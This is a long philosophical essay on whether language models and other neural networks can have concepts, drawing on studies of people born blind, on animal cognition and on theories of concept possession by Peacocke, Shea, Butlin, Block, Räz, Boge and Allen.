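Brain imaging suggests that some of this knowledge is stored differently. Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, scanned twelve people born blind and fourteen sighted people as they processed words. Some words named things that blind people can perceive through other senses, such as "rain", "beach" and "square". Others, from the same subject areas, named things that only sight reveals, such as "rainbow", "island" and "red". The second kind produced more activity in the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe, near the front of the brain's side, in the blind group but not in the sighted group. This region overlapped with one that, in both groups, responded more to abstract words, such as "freedom", than to words for everyday objects. But a neighbouring region still responded more to "freedom"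 than to "rainbow", so the blind participants did not represent a rainbow in the same way as an abstract concept.

*Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020) reports a related comparison of how sighted and blind people's brains store knowledge of object colours. Some regions supported that knowledge only in sighted people, including one towards the back of the brain that Lu, Wang and Bi (2023), in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, identify as the posterior fusiform gyrus. The upper left anterior temporal lobe supported it in both groups. Sighted people therefore seem to store the colour of roses in two forms, only one of which depends on having seen them. The form that doesn't depend on sight seems to matter to sighted people too, since dementia patients with damage to the anterior temporal lobe struggle with the colours of objects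 even when their visual areas are relatively normal, according to Neuroscience News' *Color Knowledge Tied to Language-Visual Brain Circuitry*.

Someone who accepts the experience condition can reply that "red" expresses two concepts, and that blind people have only the one that doesn't require seeing red. That would protect the condition for a small class of concepts, but not for concepts such as *island* or *moon*. Blind people can neither see nor touch the moon, yet hardly anyone would deny that a blind adult has the concept of it. The moon is therefore a better counterexample than red, because it was already disputed whether blind people have the concept of red.

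A blind person can have the concept of the moon without ever having perceived it, so a thinker need not have perceived a thing to have the concept of it. The thinker may still need to have perceived something, because a blind person can feel, hear and smell, and can learn about the moon by building on concepts of round things and distant things. Even Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, learned language through touch. There is no human test case for a mind with no senses at all, so we can't use evidence from people to determine whether such a mind could have concepts.

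### What text alone teaches about colour

Researchers can at least test how much of blind people's knowledge a system can get from text. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared language models' vectors for colour words with CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of colours in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. The structures partly matched, so words for similar colours tended to have similar vectors. Larger models did better than smaller ones. A cruder method, based on how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, recovered some of the structure, but much less. According to the *Consensus Paper* on research into abstract concepts, many blind people have also learned that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle.

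The similarities between colours don't determine which colour a word refers to. A map drawn only from the distances between unnamed towns would fit those distances just as well if it were flipped over. Text also identifies the colours, in effect, because it links red with blood and green with grass. A person born blind has to rely on much the same links, though she may also have touched blood and grass.

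Hauptman and colleagues asked a text-only version of GPT-4 from 2023 to estimate the colourfulness of their sixty objects. Its estimates correlated at 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people, lower than the two human groups' correlations with the sighted reference group. The researchers also compared the difference in colourfulness within each pair, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book had than the manual. On this measure GPT-4 correlated with blind people at 0.60 but with sighted people at only 0.23, which could be chance. The researchers conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn colourfulness from language in partly different ways. That may be right, but these figures are weak evidence for it, since GPT-4 correlated with the blind participants slightly more strongly than the sighted participants did (0.51). GPT-4's explanations are no better as evidence, since it justified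 one answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen" although it had never seen any.

### Concepts as an interface

Shea's 2024 book *Concepts at the Interface* gives the senses a different role. Machery (2026) explains in a review of the same title that Shea treats a concept as a label in working memory, the small store that holds what someone is currently thinking about. Labels combine into thoughts, and a thinker can reason with them by form alone. For example, a thinker can infer that some plants are purple from "lavender is a purple plant", and the same inference works for heather. But each label also gives access to what Shea calls *informational models*, which include mental images, cognitive maps, motor skills and stored beliefs.

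The philosopher Sarah Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, illustrates how the two work together. Someone wondering whether to plant lavender by the front door can picture it there, imagine the hum of bees as she leaves the house, and recall that lavender does well in south-facing spots. She can decide on that basis without turning the picture into sentences. Fisher calls the ability to plug a concept into such systems and play out a scene "plug-and-playability".

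Shea thinks that this ability helps people with the *frame problem*, the problem of finding what is relevant to a question when almost anything one knows might be. A woman planting lavender doesn't check every belief she has, but if she imagines the bees, she may remember that her son is allergic to stings. Machery doubts that this fully solves the problem, since she first has to imagine the right things. He also asks what makes an informational model belong to a particular concept. Thinking about cats can call up images of cats, but it can also make Machery think about poetry, which presumably isn't part of what *cat* labels. Until we know which connections belong to a concept, it is hard to say which ones a machine would need, and so what to test for.

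Fisher argues that language models fail the test however we draw that line. They can't see, smell or pick lavender, so they can't simulate doing so. She also thinks they have nothing like a long-term memory for facts about lavender, because they generate a fresh continuation for every prompt. Her point about memory is weaker, because a model's connection strengths stay the same from one prompt to the next, and something in them must explain why it keeps giving sensible advice about lavender. Her point about the senses is much stronger for a model that handles only text, but it shows that the model has no concepts only if plug-and-playability is necessary for having them.

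Evidence from the brain doesn't show that having a concept requires a sensory or motor connection. Reading the word "kick" activates parts of the motor cortex associated with the legs. But as *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out, this activity might be necessary for representing the word's meaning, merely useful, or neither. The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives the example of Zion Clark, an athlete born without legs. Clark has no mechanism for kicking, but he can certainly understand a sentence about someone kicking the winning penalty. So a concept doesn't need the particular motor connection that it has for most people. Perhaps it still needs some sensory or motor connection, and Clark has plenty of others, as Helen Keller did.

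Shea does not defend the test as a necessary condition. In his reply to Fisher, Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, agrees that current systems cannot run the simulations that people do, but says that the ability to run them may be typical of human thought without being required for having concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that we can define more or less demandingly. On a narrow definition, which asks only for general-purpose combination, young children, some computers and perhaps some animals have concepts. The cost is that having concepts, in this sense, no longer brings with it the powerful kind of thinking that the book describes. (Shea began by pointing to examples of concepts, so he is free to revise his account of what they have in common.)

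Shea also doubts that a text-only model is as cut off from the senses as it looks. If it has learned how colours resemble one another, it may already have a special-purpose representation of colour in which it could run something like a simulation. Shea leaves open whether that would count as *sensory*. Either way, Fisher has identified a real difference between people and language models. People can use their concept of lavender in ways that a text-only model could not use its own, if it has one. But concluding from this that the model has no such concept requires a definition that Shea declines to insist on.

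### What comes to mind at "justice"

Plug-and-playability is hard to measure, but what a word brings to mind is easier. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) took two experiments previously done with people and repeated them on 21 language models, including some of the strongest commercial models of the time. They used abstract words, such as "justice", that don't refer to anything in particular we can see or touch. In the main experiment, each model listed four properties or associations for each of 293 nouns, ten times per noun. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: perception and movement, emotion and other inner states, social matters, and mere verbal association.

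Compared with people, the models gave more verbal associations and mentioned inner states less. To check whether models and people used each category for the same words, the researchers calculated the share of answers in each category for every word and correlated the models' shares with people's. The best model's correlation averaged about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two panels of people. Bigger models did no better, and neither did three models that also process images. In the second experiment, which used 236 abstract words and different categories, the best correlation was between 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.91 for people.

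These human figures make the gap look larger than it is. They measure how well one panel's average answers predict another's, and one person's answers are much noisier than a panel's average. In the second experiment, about thirty people answered for each word. If panels of *N* = 30 agree at *R* = 0.91, the formula usually applied to such averages gives an agreement between two individuals of *R*/(*N* − (*N* − 1)*R*), or about 0.25. The expected correlation between one individual and a panel is then √(0.25 × 0.91), or about 0.48. This is a rough estimate, and the comparison favours the models because their scores are averages over ten runs, but it suggests that a single person would also fall far short of 0.91. The models' answers correlated much better with one another's than with people's, which is stronger evidence of a difference, since the models seem to share a pattern that people don't.

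Chlapanis and colleagues found that models do better on concrete words than on abstract ones, but the best model still scored only 0.53 on concrete words, compared with a human figure above 0.9. These results don't support their claim that the gap is specific to abstract words.

The gap shrinks when the question is more direct. In a third experiment, the models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on how strongly they related each one to colour, touch, emotion, morality and ten other dimensions. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76. The study gives the human ceiling as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another. Larger models were much better at rating sensory qualities, though not movement. The researchers also found features inside two smaller models that track some of these dimensions. They conclude that the models can recover the dimensions when asked about them, but don't draw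 on them as people do when answering freely.

Similarly, most of the blind people who didn't sort fruit by colour could name the colours when asked, and we don't conclude that they lack the concept of a fruit. People with very different associations with justice can also disagree about whether a verdict was just, which they could hardly do if they were thinking about different things. So a difference in what comes to mind is, on its own, evidence of a different conception. It would be evidence of a missing concept only if having the concept required human-like grounding. According to some theories of grounded cognition it does, but the experiment doesn't depend on that view and can't confirm it.

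### What the system is for

Butlin thinks that whether a system can have a concept depends on the system's function. He compares GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT that was new when he wrote, with a chatbot that a health company might build to question patients and suggest a diagnosis. Although both would handle only text, he argues that the medical chatbot could have the concept of skin and GPT-3 could not.

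Butlin's argument starts from a theory of representation on which an internal state represents skin only if it has the function of carrying information about skin. The functions of a system's parts depend on the function of the whole. The medical chatbot succeeds if its diagnosis is right, which depends on whether the patient really has a red patch on her calf, so it needs internal states that track the patch. GPT-3 succeeds if it continues a text in a likely way, and Butlin says it needs to represent only words and how they go together to do that. The medical chatbot must also be able to recombine its representations, as the generality constraint requires, but Butlin sees no reason why a chatbot couldn't.

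Butlin argues that GPT-3 could answer about 64 per cent of the questions in one trivia test without knowing anything about the world, because true sentences are often common sentences. GPT-3 could say that Richard I came before John because people often write that, and it could be expected to repeat popular mistakes for the same reason. Somebody might use GPT-3 to answer medical questions, but on Butlin's account this wouldn't change what its parts represent. That depends on its *proper function*, the function that guided its making, and not on uses people find for it afterwards.

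This explains how a machine could represent skin, but not how it could share *our* concept of skin when it has never seen or felt any. Butlin relies on *social externalism*, the view that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on her language community. Someone who knows almost nothing about viruses can still think about them, because she uses the word as others do and accepts correction from experts. A chatbot could do the same. If a patient corrected it for calling a felt-tip mark a "tattoo", and it changed how it used the word from then on, it would be deferring to her as people defer to one another. It could also keep track of headaches by relying on what patients tell it, much as someone who can't recognise a curlew's call can rely on a friend who can.

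The function condition works well for blind people, who have practical uses for colour, such as choosing a shirt that goes with their trousers, and succeed or fail depending on the shirt's colour. It is stricter for pure text predictors, perhaps too strict. Representing what heat does to ice helps a predictor continue a story in which someone puts a tray of ice in a hot oven. Butlin can answer that the prediction succeeds if it matches the text, even when the text is wrong about ice. But a state can be useful for predicting text because it keeps track of ice, and it isn't obvious why that final goal should stop the state from being about ice.

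Few people now talk to a pure text predictor. Post-training changes the network, so by Butlin's standard it can give the network new proper functions. It is less clear what those functions are. If developers reward a model for answers that people rank highly, its function might be to inform people or only to please them, since people may rank a wrong answer highly when they can't tell it is wrong. The function is clearer when training rewards a result outside the conversation. For example, a model rewarded for writing programs that run correctly succeeds or fails because of what the programs do. That would support crediting it with concepts of programs and errors, but not with the concept *skin*.

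On this view, tools and cameras make a difference only if they are involved during training. If a hospital connects an already trained language model to a thermometer, the model gains a new use, but by Butlin's reasoning the connection alone would give it no new representations of temperature. A model that learned from pictures of rashes, and whose developers corrected it when it misdescribed them, is a better candidate for representing rashes. Even then, it might represent only the look of the pictures, as the pigeons may have done with trees. If designers train a robot to pick up cups by rewarding it when it holds one, the robot has a function that concerns cups rather than pictures of them. Shea says that a language model working with a robot's controller might count as using sensorimotor knowledge, so the same training could also help the language model meet the interface condition.

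Butlin's view implies that two identical networks can have different concepts, which is hard to accept. Suppose one company trains a network to diagnose patients, another trains one only to continue transcripts of medical consultations, and the two networks end up with exactly the same connection strengths. They would give the same answers to every patient, but only the first would have the concept of a rash. Defenders of functional theories accept similar results elsewhere, because they think what a heart is for depends on its history and not just on its shape. Anyone who agrees with them would have to look at how developers trained a model, concept by concept, before deciding whether it meets the condition.

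## Sufficient conditions: what would be enough

A system could meet every necessary condition in the last two sections and still lack a concept, because there may be further conditions nobody has thought of. To prove that it has the concept, we need a sufficient condition, one that guarantees the concept in every possible case. A single coherent counterexample refutes such a condition, even if the example is contrived and involves a system nobody could build.

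### What it takes to have "and"

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed to say what each concept is by saying what a thinker must do to have it. He called these requirements *possession conditions*. His model case is conjunction, the concept that English speakers express with "and". Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, restates the proposal as a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. A thinker has the concept of conjunction if and only if she has exactly one concept, C, for which she finds these inferences "primitively compelling", and does so because of their form:

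1. from *p* and *q*, taken separately, to *p* C *q*
2. from *p* C *q* to *p*
3. from *p* C *q* to *q*

Someone who believes that it is raining and that it is cold will directly infer that it is raining C it is cold. From that thought, she will directly infer either half. These inferences are *primitively* compelling if she doesn't derive them from anything more basic and doesn't need to check them against anything else.

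Peacocke then takes the concept's meaning to be whatever makes these inferences preserve truth. By the first inference, *p* C *q* is true when *p* and *q* are both true. By the second it can't be true when *p* is false, and by the third it can't be true when *q* is false. Only the truth table for "and" fits. A thinker who accepted only the first inference might have the concept of "or" instead, since "it is raining or it is cold" also follows from the two beliefs together.

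For perceptual concepts, the conditions concern what a thinker is disposed to judge when she sees things. The condition for *red* may mention red things, but it can't mention the thinker's belief that they are red, because that would assume she already had the concept.

Ludwig notes that conjunction is one of the easiest cases, because its truth table exhausts its meaning. Fodor, in *Unpacking a dog*, asks how the method would work for dogs. People who have the concept of a dog can make any number of inferences with it, such as the one from "dog bath" to "bath for dogs", but they could have the concept without most of them. Peacocke needs a way to tell which inferences are essential, and Fodor suspects that no informative ones are. Even the inference from "dog" to "animal" fails in an example he takes from Hilary Putnam, in which dogs turn out to be Martian robots. Someone there could have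 the concept and rightly reject the inference. Fodor prefers to say that having the concept of a dog is being able to think about dogs. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help us find out whether a network can think about dogs.

A different problem matters more for machines. Ludwig observes that Peacocke explains what makes an inference *primitively* compelling but not what it is to find one compelling. A short computer program could apply the three rules above to strings of symbols. It would do so because of the strings' form, without deriving the rules from anything or checking them against anything. If that counts as finding an inference compelling, the program has the concept of conjunction. If finding an inference compelling means being drawn to *believe* its conclusion, the program probably doesn't qualify. But then the condition applies only to things that have beliefs, so we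 could use it to identify which of a thinker's concepts is "and", but not to decide whether a machine is a thinker.

### Alex and the colour green

Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, begin with animals, especially a grey parrot called Alex, whom Irene Pepperberg trained to answer spoken questions. If she showed Alex a round green object and asked "What color?", he said "green". If she asked "What shape?", he said "round". He saw the same object both times, so what he saw can't explain why his answers differed. He could also do this with objects he had never seen before.

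One reader's notes on the paper, from 2007, list four requirements for having a perceptual concept such as *red*:

- The system has a stable representation of redness across a range of objects.
- It can also represent other properties of the same objects.
- It can pick out redness when the redness does not itself draw attention.
- It represents red as a colour, and not, say, as a warning of danger.

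The last requirement is for what Newen and Bartels call a minimal semantic net. According to Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, a system that has the concept of red needs, at least, a concept of one contrasting colour and concepts of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes. With *red*, *green*, *round* and *square*, it can represent four sorts of object, but it can't combine red with green or round with square. Fodor would reject even this minimum, since the central claim of his later book on concepts, according to Stainton and Viger (2000), is that having one concept never requires having any other.

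It is unclear whether Newen and Bartels's list is meant to be sufficient. *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* gives a shorter version in which a system has the concept of red "only if" it meets the requirements, which makes them necessary conditions. But Newen and Bartels conclude that grey parrots and apes can reasonably be said to use conceptual representations. That doesn't follow if the animals merely meet some necessary conditions, just as it doesn't follow that Ruth is a grandmother because she has had a child. To support the conclusion, the requirements must also be jointly sufficient, or at least provide good grounds for attributing concepts. The hard cases below test whether they are sufficient.

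### An undemanding standard for networks

Tim Räz's standard is easier to meet. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz, 2022) discusses neural networks that classify images, and adopts what he calls an undemanding theory of concept possession. The theory ties concepts to abilities and doesn't require consciousness or mental states. A network has to recognise at least some of the things that fall under the concept, through patterns in its internal activity. It also has to represent some of the concept's inferential relations, for example that a cat is an animal, has four legs and a head, and usually has fur.

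Under Räz's second requirement, a network must sort things into classes and also represent something about how those classes are alike and how they differ. A network that learns to tell cats, dogs and cows apart might do this by developing a representation of paws, which helps it recognize both cats and dogs, and one of horns, which helps only with cows.

An explication replaces a vague notion with a more precise one for some purpose, so we judge it partly by how useful it is. Räz doesn't say that his explication is sufficient for having a concept in any other sense. But anyone who uses it to conclude that a network has the concept of a cat is treating it as sufficient, so we can fairly test it as we test the others.

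### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He holds that two systems could be disposed to behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence. To show this, he imagines a machine that can hold a conversation of some fixed length. The encyclopedia article *Blockhead (thought experiment)* explains that only finitely many sentences could open such a conversation, that each has only finitely many sensible replies, and so on. In principle, then, programmers could store a sensible reply for every point the conversation might reach. The machine looks up what has been said so far and prints the stored reply.

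If the other person could choose from only a thousand remarks at each of twenty turns, the table would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations. No language model has anywhere near that many connection strengths, so none can be a table of this kind. But a sufficient condition must hold in every possible case, including this machine, and hardly anyone would say that the machine has the concepts it talks about just because it can look up replies.

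Suppose the machine outputs "yes" when asked whether "it is raining" follows from "it is raining and cold". It also gives the right answer about snow and darkness, but from a different entry in the table, and we could delete either entry without affecting the other. Nothing in the machine responds to the form that the two inferences share. It therefore fails Peacocke's condition, which requires a thinker to find the inferences compelling *because* of their form, though it would meet a condition that required only the right answers.

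The machine could also answer questions about the colours and shapes of objects that we describe to it, as Alex did with objects that he saw. Boge reports that Newen and Bartels count their criteria as met if attributing the relevant abilities is the most fruitful way to explain a system's behaviour. It would be for someone who has only talked to the machine, but not for someone who has seen the table. If the first person's explanation is good enough, the machine meets the criteria. If the explanation must still be the most fruitful one after we look inside the system, the machine doesn't meet them, but then nobody could tell from Alex's answers alone that he did.

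Räz's standard raises a similar question about what counts as representing an inferential relation. The table lists "yes" beside "Is a cat an animal?", along with thousands of other correct answers about cats. If that is enough, the machine does well on the inferential half of the standard. We could instead require the system to use the same representation of cats in all these answers. That would exclude the machine and fit Räz's interest in internal patterns, but it would make the standard more demanding than it looks.

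Someone could agree with Block that the machine has no concepts but disagree about why. Its programmers settled every reply in advance, so any thought behind the replies may be theirs, as Davidson suspected of fluent machines in general. On that view, the machine lacks concepts because of its history, not its processing. Either way, giving the right answers isn't sufficient for having the concept.

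### Words we only half understand

The philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so the man must be wrong, and he would accept his doctor's correction. Like Butlin, Burge held that the language community helps determine what the man's word refers to, so Burge concluded that the belief was about arthritis all along.

Peacocke accepts Burge's conclusion about the man's belief but denies that the man has the concept of arthritis. *Fully Understanding Concept Possession* (Verdejo 2018) explains why someone with Peacocke's aims would have to deny that he has the concept. Suppose that a concept's possession conditions specify exactly which concept it is, and that meeting them consists in understanding the concept. Then anyone who understands the concept only partly doesn't meet them. At most, we may *attribute* beliefs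 about arthritis to the man by a looser standard.

This position is uncomfortable because it means the man can believe he has arthritis without having the concept of arthritis, although concepts were supposed to be the parts that beliefs are made of. Ludwig also points out that when the man learns of somebody new, he can presumably think she has arthritis too, so he can freely recombine a concept he supposedly lacks.

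Verdejo thinks that Peacocke's earlier view is wrong and that people have indefinitely many concepts they only partly understand. He notes that Peacocke's more recent work seems to allow this. Verdejo treats possession as all-or-nothing and understanding as a matter of degree. This creates what he calls the *determination challenge*. If the man and his doctor have the same concept, the conditions for having it must be loose enough for the man to meet but strict enough to make it the concept of arthritis rather than, say, rheumatism. Verdejo presents this as a problem theorists have to face and doesn't claim to have solved it.

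The man is a problem for Peacocke's condition only because Peacocke means it to be necessary as well as sufficient. Newen and Bartels's list is for perceptual concepts, so it doesn't settle his case. He meets Räz's two requirements fairly easily, since he can recognise some cases of arthritis, such as the stiffness in his own fingers, and knows that arthritis is a painful disease.

Deference is not enough by itself. A tape recorder can play back a word that doctors understand without having their concept. The man also knows what diseases are, has beliefs about his own, and is ready to change them when someone better informed corrects him. This is why Butlin's medical chatbot had to change how it used "tattoo" after a correction, rather than just repeat the word.

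### Wolves in the snow

A network can also sort correctly for the wrong reason. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, cites one that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If every wolf in its photographs stood in snow and no husky did, the network would be right every time without having learned anything about what makes an animal a wolf.

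Such a network fails Newen and Bartels's first requirement, because it consistently represents snow, rather than wolves, from one picture to the next. It would probably also fail any condition Peacocke might give for *wolf*, since that condition would have to connect the concept with wolves rather than their surroundings. Fodor's simpler account doesn't avoid the problem, because he would have to explain what makes an internal state a thought about wolves, and why the state in this network isn't about snow.

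Suppose the network is trained to classify fifty kinds of animal and represents wolves as having four legs, fur and a tail, but still uses snow to tell them from huskies. It now seems to meet both of Räz's requirements, because it recognises wolves, at least in photographs from its own dataset, and represents several of the right inferential relations.

That result is less absurd than it sounds, because a tourist who can distinguish wolves from huskies only by the scenery still has the concept of a wolf. But if a ranger told her that the animal in the snow was a husky, she would believe him and stop relying on the snow. The network can't correct itself this way, and will keep classifying by the snow until researchers retrain it on better photographs. Räz's requirements don't include this difference, so they can't explain why we credit the tourist with the concept more readily than the network.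 We could add a requirement that the system be able to discount a misleading cue, but then Räz's standard would no longer be easy to meet.

### Too easy or too hard

In each of these cases, a generous reading of the condition let in something that few people would credit with the concept, such as the table, the little logic program or the snow-spotting network. A strict reading kept it out, but may also exclude children and animals. Ludwig worries that finding an inference compelling because of its form may involve recognising that form, which would require the thinker to have some notion of a connective already. Few three-year-olds have one, but they understand what they will get when someone promises them cake and ice cream. Similarly, by Newen and Bartels's list, a toddler who brings the red cup when asked but hasn't grasped that "red" and "green" answer the same question doesn't have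 the concept of red.

A demanding sufficient condition excludes the toddler only if we also treat it as necessary, by taking it as an account of what having the concept *is*. We could avoid the dilemma by looking for a condition that is merely sufficient. Finding one is easy if we make it strong enough. For example, anything that can do all that an ordinary adult can do with the word "red", and does it with the same kind of brain and upbringing, surely has the concept. But only people whose grasp of the concept nobody doubted would meet that condition. A useful sufficient condition would have to be weak enough for a disputed system to meet and still strong enough to guarantee that the system has the concept. None of the three proposals clearly meets both requirements.

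Freiesleben offers a way to soften the dilemma. He says that learning a concept comes in degrees, and gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but goes wrong with negative ones. It would be silly to insist that she either has the concept of addition or doesn't. The same goes for the toddler with the cup, and perhaps for the man with arthritis, though Verdejo would say that only their understanding is incomplete. (Freiesleben also doubts that anyone can give necessary and sufficient conditions for something's being a concept. He settles for family resemblances, although he calls the two he relies on, applying a concept to things and performing tasks with it, "essential".)

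Treating the question as a matter of degree helps less with the machines. If we measure degrees by right answers, the stored table scores as high as any person, and the wolf network classifies all of its own photographs correctly. To rank them lower, we have to give weight to how they reach their answers, but the disagreement was about whether that should count.

Another reply is that researchers use several notions of a concept, as Shea pointed out about research on animals, and that a condition can be too weak for one notion but right for another. Even researchers who start from psychology list different requirements. Paternoster requires multimodality, which a text-only system would presumably lack, but Räz's standard doesn't mention it.

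This reply avoids a lot of pointless argument, and Räz can use his own notion as long as he says what it is. But the snow-spotting network is still a poor candidate for having a concept of wolves in any sense that requires the concept to be about wolves. The reply also doesn't justify showing that a network has a concept in a less demanding sense and then drawing conclusions that require a more demanding one. For example, showing that a network has the concept of a cat by Räz's standard doesn't show that it can wonder whether cats get lonely.

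### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge responds to the dilemma by crediting networks with something less than concepts, which he calls *functional concept proxies*. He compares a proxy to a colleague who votes for you at a board meeting but doesn't take over the rest of your job. A structure in a network is a proxy relative to a set of tasks, *T*, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept would in every task in *T*, but not in at least one task outside *T*.

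One of Boge's examples is a network that generates pictures. In 2018, David Bau and colleagues found that as they switched off more of the units linked to trees, fewer trees appeared. In drawing trees, then, those units did what a concept of a tree might do. But some other units produced smudges of greyish violet. Boge argues that if a network connects beds with smudges as readily as with other things in a bedroom, it has probably learned only which patterns of pixels go together.

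He reaches the same verdict about a network that Chang and colleagues trained to pick out simulated particle collisions. In one set of simulations, the network did no better than guessing once they had removed the information about a particle's mass, so its success depended on that information. Boge still finds it implausible that the network had the concept of mass, because it had no conception of particles, or of their scattering and decaying.

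Boge names "finding the right vocabulary" as part of his paper's main contribution, but part of the matter is empirical. Experiments can show whether a structure plays a certain role in one task and fails to play it in another, and Boge expects small changes to reveal the failures. In one well-known case, researchers added a faint pattern of noise to a picture of a panda, and a network classified the result as a gibbon with more confidence than it had classified the original as a panda. Boge would hold an animal to the same standard. If Alex had seen only circles and correctly called a yellow ellipse round, but went wrong when somebody made it slightly longer and darker, Boge says we should conclude that Alex had merely grouped some stimuli together.

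But calling the structure a stand-in, and not a partly learned concept, is largely a choice of words. If *T* is sums of positive numbers, whatever lets Freiesleben's child add plays the right role throughout *T* but fails when the numbers are negative, so by Boge's definition it might be only a proxy. Boge could reply that her mistakes are of a different kind from the network's, since she has confused numbers with other numbers and not with smudges. That is a good reason to be more generous to her, but the definition depends only on whether the structure fails at some task outside *T*.

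The definition is also very easy to meet. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for the concept of a person, though only because its designers built one in. He is more interested in the proxies that networks develop for themselves. Even so, we learn very little from the fact that a system has a proxy until we know how wide *T* is and how the system fails outside it.

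The networks Boge discusses are from before 2024, and most do one narrow task. He doesn't claim to have settled the question for later networks. He expects that crediting networks with actual concepts will become "a lot more defensible" as they come to take in several kinds of input.

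## Good grounds: evidence that falls short of proof

Colin Allen doesn't have to choose between a standard that is too easy and one that is too hard, because he doesn't try to guarantee anything. His 1999 paper *Animal Concepts Revisited* is about when it is reasonable to think that an animal has a concept, and leaves open what having one consists in. He proposes that we may reasonably attribute the concept of an X to an organism whenever it:

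1. systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs,
2. can detect some of its own errors in telling Xs from non-Xs, and
3. can learn to tell them apart better because it can detect those errors.

An animal can meet this criterion even if it often mistakes bushes for trees, as long as it can catch some of its mistakes. In practice it has to make a few, or nobody could find out whether it catches them.

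The conditions also overlap. An animal can't meet the third without meeting the second, and it could hardly get better at telling trees from other things if it couldn't tell them apart at all. So meeting all three counts as one piece of evidence that the animal has the concept, rather than three.

### Noticing a mistake

Allen asks for error detection because he thinks that, unlike discrimination, it requires an internal standard. By this he means a representation of the world that doesn't depend on what the creature is perceiving at that moment. A creature that has only a link between a certain look and a certain response will respond to a fake with the right look, and nothing in the creature will conflict with that response. To discover the mistake, it would have to compare its response with something other than the look that prompted it. Allen thinks we can reasonably call the internal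 standard a concept.

The ants that carry out their dead seem to have no such standard. They meet the first condition, since they remove dead ants and leave most living ones alone. But when an experimenter daubs a living ant with oleic acid, which the ants treat as a sign of death, nothing it does can count as evidence to its nestmates that it is alive. People can make a similar mistake, for example when a drug makes someone seem dead. But Allen and Hauser point out that people who have been fooled this way are normally more careful afterwards about what they take as a sign of death.

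This does the ants little harm in an undisturbed nest. Allen and Hauser suggest that the general ability to form concepts is useful in more variable environments, such as those in which monkeys evolved.

Allen's subtitle mentions "self-monitoring", so he presumably wants the animal itself to compare its responses with the right answers. In the tree-sorting experiment, the apparatus made that comparison. Pigeons got no food when they pecked at a treeless slide, and over many sessions they learned to peck at such slides less, but they only had to register whether they were fed. If this counted as detecting errors, any animal that can learn from food would meet all three conditions, and the conditions would require little more than discrimination.

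An animal can meet this requirement even if it needs new perceptions to find its mistakes. Someone who jumps back from what looks like a snake usually has to look again to see that it is a stick. The second look reveals the mistake only to someone who can compare what they see with what a snake would look like or do. Allen's argument needs only this comparison, and requiring monkeys or people to correct themselves without looking again would be asking too much.

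### Blood on the socks

Allen explains good grounds by comparing his conditions to a victim's blood on a pair of socks. The blood is good grounds for believing that the owner of the socks is a murderer. But many murderers get no blood on their socks, and a paramedic who tried to save the victim may have blood on hers.

Let *C* be the claim that an animal has the concept and *E* the evidence, such as its passing a test of error detection. The evidence supports attributing the concept when *P*(*E*|*C*), the probability that the animal would pass if it had the concept, is greater than *P*(*E*|not *C*), the probability that it would pass if it didn't.

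Here is an invented example. A researcher thinks it as likely as not that a certain monkey has the concept of a leopard, so her *prior*, the probability she starts with, is 0.5. She also thinks that 80 per cent of monkeys with the concept would pass her test, and 5 per cent of monkeys without it. If the monkey passes, the probability that it has the concept becomes

*P*(*C*|*E*) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94.

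If 100 of 200 monkeys have the concept, and 80 of those pass the test along with 5 of the others, then 80 of the 85 that pass have the concept, or about 94 per cent. Of the 115 that fail, 20 have it, or about 17 per cent. Failing this test would therefore be fairly strong evidence that a monkey lacks the concept, even though passing isn't necessary for having it.

Evidence can support an attribution without making it reasonable. If the researcher had started by giving the monkey a 1 per cent chance of having the concept, the same result would have raised that to about 14 per cent, and she should still think it probably lacks the concept. Someone who is certain, on Davidson's grounds, that no speechless animal has concepts starts at zero and stays there whatever the monkey does. So when Allen says an attribution is reasonable "whenever" an animal meets his conditions, he must be assuming that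 the animal wasn't very unlikely to have the concept in the first place.

How much a second test adds depends on whether it is independent of the first. If the monkey also passes a second, independent test with the same figures, the probability that it has the concept rises above 99 per cent. But if monkeys without the concept can pass both tests by the same trick, the second result adds very little. This is one reason to prefer varied evidence. Allen and Hauser ask for such evidence when they say that an animal with a concept should be able to draw on several kinds of perception and use what it learns in a range of situations.

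### Monkeys that refine their alarm calls

Vervet monkeys in East Africa give one alarm call for leopards, another for eagles and a third for snakes. Other vervets climb into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up and hide in the bushes at the eagle call, and stand on their hind legs and search the grass at the snake call. Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney observed that young monkeys sometimes get the calls wrong and improve over time. Vervets also sometimes give false alarms, apparently to trick a rival group, and they gradually stop paying attention to a companion who keeps raising them. Parellada follows the philosopher Achim Stephan in thinking that this behavior seems to meet Allen's conditions.

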